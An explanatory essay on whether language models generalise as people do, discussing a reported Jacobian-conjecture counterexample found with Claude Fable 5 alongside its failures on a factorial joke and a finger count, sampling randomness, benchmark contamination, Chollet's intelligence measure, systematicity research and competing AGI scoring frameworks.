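# Human-like generalisation as a test for artificial general intelligence, and how brittle language models are

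## How can a system solve research problems and fail easy questions?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Many add that the system must generalise, or apply what it learned from some cases to new ones, about as reliably as people do. Most of the debate is currently about language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from huge collections of text and produce text in reply. Their abilities are usually called "jagged" because the models perform very well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find similar or easier.

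The summer of 2026 supplied a case with both halves in one model. On 19 July, during the World Cup final, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard, had the company's model Claude Fable 5 working on the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture took its current form in 1939, and as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) recounts, the Fields medallist Stephen Smale put it on a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the coming century. It concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new point by adding and multiplying its coordinates. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or squashes space around each point. The conjecture held that if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, some other polynomial map reverses the first one. Alpöge and Fable found a map in three dimensions that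 breaks the rule:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can check the three points by hand, but finding the map is much harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, compared the roughly 1,300 equations that must hold at once with the 120 degrees of freedom of a generic polynomial of that size, and judged that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. Within a day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

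The other half comes from a newsletter post of August 2026, AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*. Its writer had not understood a popular maths meme and pasted it into Fable for an explanation. In the meme, three characters work out 1 + 1×0. A fool gets it wrong, presumably by going left to right like an old calculator, which gives 0. An earnest character corrects him: 1 + (1×0) = 1. Then the cartoon creature Pikachu calmly answers "0!", which at a glance looks like an excited zero but is also the notation for zero factorial, and zero factorial equals 1. Fable missed the factorial and explained that the joke lay in the earnest character being the only one who was right. Google's Gemini got it. OpenAI's Sol got it on some trials and not on others. (One human reader missed it too, and admitted to having made zero-factorial jokes before.)

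The same post had a picture of a hand with six digits, and Fable counted five. When a reader repeated the test in a private browser window, Fable counted correctly at every effort setting, though it still missed the joke. The writer then tried again in fresh windows, and AGI Friday reports that Fable was wrong all three times, while its sibling model Opus was right all four times. The writer called the mismatch baffling. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* had found in June that Fable 5 was among the strongest models on a range of image tasks, so generally poor vision is not a good explanation.

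### How a model arrives at an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in each of billions or trillions of examples. Whenever a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network. After weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model can continue text plausibly. Much of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Fable 5 went through both stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model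 lists its training material as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

Automatic grading probably explains part of why a system can solve research problems and fail easy questions. It rewards tasks whose answers are hard to find and easy to check, such as the Jacobian counterexample, and nobody has an automatic grader for whether a joke is funny. But Fable also miscounted fingers, and a finger count is as easy to grade as anything in mathematics, so grading explains at most half of the puzzle.

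Training then ends, and the weights stay fixed while people use the model. It can learn about later events only through the conversation or a search. A couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, a blogger asked Claude what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that the question rested on a mistake, because no counterexample existed (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*).

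To answer a question, the model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the step that repeats for each one. The network turns everything in its input so far into a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

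Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. The software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and repeats the process. In the hand example, suppose "five" has a score of 2, "six" has a score of 1, and all other tokens are negligible. At T = 1 the model outputs "five" 73% of the time and "six" 27% of the time. At T = 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and as T approaches zero the probability of "five" approaches 100%.

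So the same question can get different answers on two runs even when nothing has changed, and a few runs are weaker evidence than they seem. At the 73% rate, three new runs would all give "five" about 39% of the time.

Random sampling alone is still an unlikely explanation for the finger reports. If Fable got that hand right half the time, one person would see three straight failures with a chance of one in eight. Another person's success at every effort setting would be about as unlikely, and the two together would happen less than once in fifty tries. Something else probably differed between the two people's runs. Hydari and Iqbal list the other requests that a server processes in the same batch, the version of the model, the tools available, and any instructions or memories that the surrounding software adds to the input. The batch matters because it can change the order in which the chips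 add numbers, and therefore the rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this effect on token probabilities and found it significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1, so it matters mainly when the model is close to undecided. The effect can still add up. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites repeated runs at temperature zero, where in theory nothing should vary, in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages.

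A model's input also includes the earlier turns of a conversation. In one long conversation, AGI Friday's writer switched from Fable to Opus after Fable had answered "five" three times. With those answers in its context, Opus also answered "five", though it had answered correctly every time in new conversations. This is only one conversation, but it fits the mechanism.

A language model adds each token it writes to the input for the next, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more to build on when it reaches its conclusion. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out these steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then justified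 each line, including why a white cube counts as dark. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra steps take computing time and can be irrelevant or repetitive.

### What a test score measures

Most claims about what models can do rest on their accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. By that measure, Fable has little room to improve in some subjects. The review *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 capabilities* reports that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable but fewer safeguards, scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 94% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Anthropic now considers saturated.

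Whether such a score predicts anything depends on how the test data relate to the training data. Researchers usually collect one pool of examples, train the system on most of it and test it on the rest. These test questions are in distribution, meaning they are new to the system but of the same kind as its training examples. Inputs of a different kind are out of distribution, and a system can do well on in-distribution questions but badly on these.

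The textbook example is a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies, described in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a 2016 paper on explaining the outputs of machine-learning systems. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its decisions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted it to work in the real world. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the decision, the number fell to three.

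The researchers had made that classifier bad on purpose. The same paper has a less contrived example, a program that distinguished online discussion posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would have given 50%. It had relied on author names and message headers. A second version, trained with many of those clues removed, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing between the two by the usual test would have picked the one that generalised worse.

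Language models are trained on so much of the internet that their training data may include test questions or close copies, so a high score may reflect memory. This problem is called contamination, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers neither track nor disclose it. Contamination is one reason the Jacobian result is stronger evidence than another olympiad score would be. Nobody had a counterexample, so there was none to memorise. As recently as February 2026, the same report listed maths problems requiring novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do.

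### Three explanations for a wrong answer

When a model gets an easy question wrong, people tend to conclude that it can't do that kind of task, and sometimes they are right. A model that lacks a skill will fail however often one repeats or varies the question.

A model may also have the skill but use it unreliably, so it gives mixed results when asked the same question repeatedly, as Sol did with the joke. Or it may have the skill only near its training data. It then gives consistent results on repeats, but starts to fail as questions become less like the familiar cases, including on some that people find no harder.

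Counting errors show this last pattern. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one edited so that the subject has an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones, though these scores are slightly inflated because they use the majority vote of 25 annotators per picture. Sixteen image-capable models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5, the best model on ordinary pictures at 96.9%, fell to 47.5%. On edited pictures, 77% of the models' errors gave the usual number for that animal or object, whereas a model that simply could not count should give all sorts of wrong numbers. Counting ability also plays some part, since accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when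 the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

The models had at least part of the information they needed. When Alzahrani and colleagues raised the weight that 14 open models gave to the relevant region of the picture, accuracy rose by 3.3 points. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), earlier models scored only 2.12% when counting the legs of three-legged and five-legged animals, although a simple readout of their vision components recovered the information with 95.26% accuracy. Neither result establishes how well a frontier model does with reasoning on. The *CounterCount* comparison ran with reasoning off, and turning it on for four open models added about four points.

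Fable's "five" looks like the same habit, since five is the usual number of digits on a hand. But the reader who got the right count at every setting shows that Fable can count correctly under some conditions, so this failure is a mixture of narrowness and unreliability. The joke is harder to classify. Every reported Fable run missed it, yet a model with near-perfect olympiad scores must have learned that zero factorial is 1. Fable failed to apply that fact when nothing in the question prompted it to.

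Asking a model the same question ten times and taking the most common answer helps if the model is right six times in ten, but not if it reliably gives the usual number of legs when that number is wrong.

How much these failures count against general intelligence depends on what it takes to generalise as people do, whether an AI has to, and whether current models can. It also matters whether a model can find and correct its own errors, since people also misread jokes and miscount, but often catch themselves. In the newsletter writer's tests with the six-fingered hand, each run in a new chat, the Claude models that miscounted kept their answer when asked to count systematically. Sol also miscounted at first, but after the same request it reached six, three times in a row.

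## What would count as generalising the way people do?

Someone who plays chess well is probably good at learning in general. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player had to learn it, and the same ability would have worked on other subjects. This inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have written the skill in, or it may have trained on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) used this difference to define intelligence. He defined skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it gains skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. If developers can supply unlimited knowledge or training data, they can give a system whatever skill they want, so a high score is little evidence of how it would handle anything else.

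In simplified form, Chollet's measure is the average of this ratio over a range of tasks:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains from practice. Both are measured as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If two learners reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and both start with 0.2 of what they need, one might take in a further 0.3 from practice while the other needs 0.8. The first learner then scores twice as high, because the score is divided by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second. Practice counts only while the learner is still learning from it. If a quick learner has what it needs after ten steps of a lesson and a slow one needs a hundred, the last ninety steps add nothing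 to the quick learner's experience.

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the training examples fall short of the real task:

difficulty = H(solution | training solution, initial system) / H(solution)

H is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The program receives whatever follows the vertical bar as input, which doesn't count towards its length. The training solution is the shortest program that gets every training example right. Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both points, but it gets a third point wrong, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and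 0.65 away from the false one.

No general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, so nobody can calculate the ratio exactly for a real system. Chollet offered it as a guide for designing tests, and accepted that other definitions may also be valid. Even a rough estimate is unfavourable to language models. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, estimate that a person learns language from 10 million to 100 million words, while a large model uses trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. A common reply is that pre-training gives a model what evolution gives people. This helps less than it seems to, because the denominator adds priors and experience together, so counting pre-training as priors doesn't remove it from the total. A better reply is that only relevant information counts, and most of those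 trillions of words are irrelevant to any particular task.

Chollet also distinguished levels of generalisation. The lowest level is for programs that do not generalise at all, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as new photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs. In-distribution tests can measure only this level. Broad generalisation means handling a whole field of activity, including situations that the developers could not have foreseen. One proposed test is whether a robot can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached the broad level, and that only humans,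 and possibly some other species, had reached the extreme level.

Chollet made a set of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC to put the definition into practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. That is a fair concern about the puzzles, but it doesn't undermine the definition, because the ratio applies to any chosen range of tasks.

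### Recombining familiar parts

Chollet's ratio measures how much a learner gets out of its experience. Researchers also disagree about whether it matters how the learner does this. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) notes that "generalisation" can mean the process of forming a rule from cases, the rule that results, or the operation of applying it to new cases. In the wolf-and-husky classifier, nothing went wrong in training or labelling as such, but the rule it produced was a general one about snow.

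People are less likely to learn a rule like that, according to Ilievski and colleagues, because they have common sense about physical objects and about what causes what, which lets them learn from a few examples. Statistical learners mostly pick up correlations, and are good at handling large and complicated data. The mathematical theory of learning mainly covers data from the same distribution as the training data, and offers no general guarantees beyond it. People overgeneralise by stereotyping, and language models by inventing facts. This comparison is between broad types of learner, so it can't establish what a particular model of 2026 can do. When people and AI systems work together, Ilievski and colleagues consider it enough for their results to match, even if their processes differ.

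The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted a model of the mind to do more than match people's results. Their 1988 argument, which *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates, starts from the fact that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and explained it by saying that thoughts have parts. If the thought is a structure such as I(a, b, c), with I for introducing, then a mind that can form it already has everything it needs to form I(b, c, a). A neural network might instead represent the whole sentence without representing Ann, Bill and Claire separately, in which case it would not be guaranteed to handle the rearranged version.

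As *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) emphasises, the systematicity claim is about representations, so good behaviour alone doesn't settle it. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences. A speaker could get by with a list of all four, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows exactly those four, when a list of three would be just as easy to have. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but objected that the theory of neural networks gave no reason to expect it.

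Most later work has tested the behaviour, which is easier to observe. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, invented a small language whose phrases stand for rows of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" triples the colour before it, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. From these examples, a reader can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

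Participants studied 14 examples and then answered 10 new queries. The 25 people whose data Lake and Baroni kept produced exactly the right row 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied. Someone guessing at a two-circle answer would be right 2.8% of the time. About a quarter of the mistakes gave one circle per word, as if "fep" were another colour.

The network was tiny by current standards, with about 1.4 million weights. It was trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules, and then tested on the human task with its weights fixed. It scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer answers. Lake and Baroni concluded that a standard network can be as systematic as people if it gets the right training. The closeness of the scores is less impressive than it looks, because the training answers included human-style mistakes at roughly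 the rate people made them. A more informative result is that the network from the best training run got every query right when it gave its most probable answer instead of sampling.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then gave a version of the network trained only on correct answers 100 random queries in the same language, trying every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25. On one query, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green, and 16% when that colour was yellow. It could learn a word that meant "repeat this *n* times" for any *n* from 2 to 8, the range in its training, but not for 9 or even 1. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle rules of that length either.

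The comparison with humans is incomplete because no people were tested on these new queries, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. It would be surprising if someone who could repeat a colour eight times could not repeat it nine times. Lake and Baroni had already written that the method does not carry over to episodes unlike those in training. So the two sides disagree less about what the network can do than about whether that counts as systematicity.

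GPT-4, OpenAI's leading large language model in 2023, got 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. Two years later Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, judged that a gap between neural networks and people remained but was smaller than ever. They pointed out that language models can combine ideas that had probably never appeared together in the training data, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, and that people don't follow rules perfectly either.

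### Noticing that a situation does not fit

A learner that recombines its concepts flawlessly can still go wrong if those concepts don't fit the case. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong (2026) argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* and the posts leading up to it that people have an ability language models lack, which he calls strong generalisation. This mix of skills lets people work and plan in new situations without losing track of what is going on, and they use it mostly without conscious thought. Roughly, a person notices that a situation does not fit the usual concepts, works out which concepts might fit better, and weighs those to reach a decision. Armstrong thinks language models are good at the weighing but bad at noticing the misfit, so they often weigh the wrong things.

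His example comes from an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong disguised the story and gave it to Claude Fable 5. In his version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the description and it would be wrong to exclude him. Fable's answer supported the second listener. It identified the story of Diogenes and advised the first listener to find a plucked bird, but did not consider that he might already be holding one.

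This is a good illustration but a weak test. It is one answer to one prompt, and, as Armstrong admits, the prompt strongly suggests a person, since "fellow" and "he" normally refer to humans. Nobody gave the puzzle to people, and many of them would probably miss the chicken too. Diogenes' audience also had the advantage of seeing it. Still, as with the zero-factorial joke, Fable did not apply relevant information it had, and here Fable itself had even mentioned the plucked bird.

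The broader theory is harder to test. Armstrong holds that nobody can yet define strong generalisation, so researchers can only write benchmarks that illustrate it, and models then pass these by finding a simpler pattern. That may well happen, but if we attribute every pass to a simpler pattern, no result could show that a model had the ability. Testing the idea requires dividing it into parts that researchers can measure separately.

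### A definition in four parts

These accounts suggest a working definition. A system generalises as people do, over some range of tasks, if it does about as well as they do at the following:

1. **Learning from little experience.** The measure is how many examples or attempts a learner needs to reach a set level of skill at a new task.
2. **Giving stable answers under irrelevant changes.** In an invented language it should not matter which colour gets which name. The measure is how much accuracy drops when such details change.
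3. **Changing its answers under relevant changes.** If Bill introduces Ann and not the other way round, the answer to "who made the introduction?" has to change. The measure is selectivity, meaning how far a choice moves when one alters the fact that should decide it.
4. **Noticing unfamiliarity.** A system should ask, check or hold back when a case lies outside what it knows. The measure has to include false alarms, since a system that treats everything as strange will never miss a strange case.

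Stability and selectivity have to be judged together. A program that answers "five" to every picture of a hand is stable when the lighting or skin colour changes, but it is wrong when the hand has six fingers. A program that answers at random often changes its answer, but not because the number of fingers has changed.

Testers also have to decide which changes are relevant and which answers are right, which is not always obvious, even in an artificial language. On the query where yellow did so badly, Goodale and Mascarenhas counted 46% of the network's answers as correct across all the colours. Accepting a second way of grouping the words, which the designers had not intended, raises the figure to 70%.

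All four measures concern behaviour, so they don't settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about explanation. A long enough list of stored answers could in principle do well on stability and selectivity, but it would fail at learning because it would have no answers for new tasks.

### How people do on these measures

People do not generalise perfectly. In the selection task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. If the rule is instead that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many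 more people correctly check the beer and the 16. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite a study in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time.

People fail in a similar way on syllogisms. The argument "all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly" sounds fine but is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be something else. Replacing "fade quickly" with "are tulips" makes the flaw obvious. Psychologists call it belief bias when people judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In both tasks, people's answers change with the subject matter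 even though the logic stays the same, which is a failure of stability by the definition above.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of these kinds and gave them to almost a thousand people in Britain and to five language models, including GPT-3.5. They added an easier task with questions like what follows if seas are smaller than puddles. People and models did well on the easy task. On the syllogisms, believable conclusions swayed both. On the card task, people had to pick exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, they did not do significantly better than that. A cash bonus for the right answer made no significant difference. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance only when the rule was realistic. The models generally scored higher than the people, and they too did better with realistic rules.

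These models are several generations old, so the results don't show what Claude or GPT can do now. The human results are still useful, and they show that generalising as people do can't mean reasoning without error, because people make errors too. It shouldn't require making the same errors either. Lake and Baroni wanted their network to make human mistakes because they were modelling human minds, but a system that always solves the abstract card task generalises no worse for avoiding those mistakes. The sensible standard is a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. The choice of group can change the verdict, since mathematicians set a higher bar on the card task than online volunteers in a hurry. For the original ARC puzzles, Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task, which shows that the puzzles are solvable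 but not what a typical person would score.

People and models also need to be tested under comparable conditions. Chollet asks for the same range of tasks, the same threshold of skill, similar prior knowledge and no more practice than a person could get. Lake and Baroni's experiment gave each side advantages the other lacked. The people practised with the response screen, had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and got corrections while they studied. Lake and Baroni also dropped five participants for inattention, and 13% of the remaining data because those people had not got the study examples right. The network had 100,000 practice episodes. It is hard to say how much of the gap between GPT-4's 58% and the people's 80.7% comes from differences like these.

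Giving people and models the same instructions doesn't make the comparison entirely fair. Lampinen and colleagues matched their instructions closely, but people clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds, while the models had to give both cards in one answer. Examples of wrong answers help people see what to avoid, but they tended to make models of that period worse, presumably because the models treated giving wrong answers as part of the task. A few worked examples took one model, Chinchilla, from strongly biased to nearly perfect on the easy comparisons. Without those examples, a tester might have concluded that Chinchilla couldn't do the logic, when it had mainly misinterpreted the question.

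## Must an AI generalise like a person to be generally intelligent?

The answer depends partly on the definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used five kinds of definition, and evidence from 2024 and 2025, to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on learning efficiency (such as Chollet's) or on a full profile of abilities did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, so someone else might reach different verdicts on particular definitions. Much of the disagreement is about uneven ability, such as whether brilliance at mathematics makes up for having no long-term memory.

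### What to do with uneven ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of statistics on which test scores rise and fall together. Most modern IQ tests follow this theory. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

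| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These are 2025 results, so they don't describe OpenAI's current models. GPT-5's zero for memory storage fits the fact that a model's weights stay fixed after training. The ability closest to generalisation is on-the-spot reasoning, or solving new problems without relying on learned habits. One of its tests is to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. On-the-spot reasoning counts for only a tenth of the total score, so a system could in principle score 90 while being unable to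 handle anything new.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that ordinary averaging lets strengths hide a complete failure. The alternative is a family of averages:

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, and p controls how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, is used instead. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of 0%. Fourati's final measure averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5's falls from 58 (its total in an earlier version of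 the scores) to 24.

The low numbers partly reflect how these averages behave near zero. If the weak ability in the example rises from 0% to 1%, the geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%, although the system has barely changed. Fourati replaces exact zeros with a tiny positive number, so GPT-5's reported geometric mean is 16 rather than 0, and a smaller replacement would have lowered it. Fourati also points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's score on a hard set of ARC puzzles, but this is weak support because percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale.

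A system scores 100 under either method only if it gets full marks on all ten abilities. Fourati and Hendrycks therefore agree on what would count as AGI, but disagree on how far a system with one large gap is from it.

Evidence from people supports both answers. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a man left without emotions by brain damage. The man was still articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Losing one faculty had ruined his judgement, and the tests had not detected it. David Duffy, in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compared language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely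 damages memory. Duffy doesn't think such deficits mean that someone lacks general intelligence. That seems right, and it is hard to reconcile with a measure on which a single zero can cancel out all the other scores.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework from March, proposes scoring an AI separately on ten cognitive faculties, without combining the scores into a total. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the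 AI beat. Burnell and colleagues treat a large weakness in any faculty as a sign that the AI will fail at some things most people can do.

This proposal is closer to the idea of human-like generalisation than the psychometric score is, because it lists learning and metacognition separately. It is still a plan, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate with imaginary systems. They report that good tests are scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

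One of their example profiles beats the human median on all ten faculties. That is a good deal higher than the level of an ordinary person, because most people are below the median on at least one. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 (and the scores followed the usual bell curves), the figure would be only one in eleven.

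Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean this tendency of scores to go together, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In people, a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores. Krakauer treated language models as the test-takers and found that one factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among those released from September 2024, it accounted for 64%. The later group had only four models, so the fall may not mean much, and the high figures partly reflect newer models being better at everything. A strong common factor also doesn't mean that a model is equally good at all tasks. It helps predict which of two models will do better on a new test, but not whether a model that can do olympiad mathematics can also count fingers.

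### Reliability as a requirement

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. By that standard, a system that lacks even one of these abilities is not AGI, however well it performs on average. Hassabis thinks AGI has not arrived but expects it soon. In April 2026 he considered it very likely within five years, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In June he put it at three to five years, and in October at two to three. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports his proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. This is a test of extreme generalisation that nearly every human would fail.

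Sutskever's complaint is about ordinary reliability. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", he told Patel. In one of his examples, a coding assistant asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He suspects that companies choose their reinforcement-learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, and compares the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first.

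Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better way of learning than the models do, because people learn mathematics and programming reliably, and those are much too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He accepts that evolution did prepare people for vision and movement, which might explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. His conclusion is an expert's impression from November 2025, supported by analogies, and he declined to discuss the technical ideas behind it.

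Sutskever also doesn't use generalisation to define AGI. He said in the same interview that "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by continuing to learn. He hopes to build something like a very bright fifteen-year-old who knows little but could learn any job.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, discusses his remark in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She argues that a person who is good at one thing is often good at similar things, but that this isn't true of AI. Models are inconsistent, express confidence when they shouldn't, and make errors that people wouldn't. Benchmark accuracy doesn't show any of this because it doesn't measure what happens when someone changes the question a little.

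She also objects to giving AI systems tests designed for humans. A bar exam helps predict how someone will perform as a lawyer partly because human candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet, but a model may have. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, whose whole method adapts human tests. They specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can write new ones. That addresses memorised answers, but it doesn't show that a task measures the same ability in a model as in a person.

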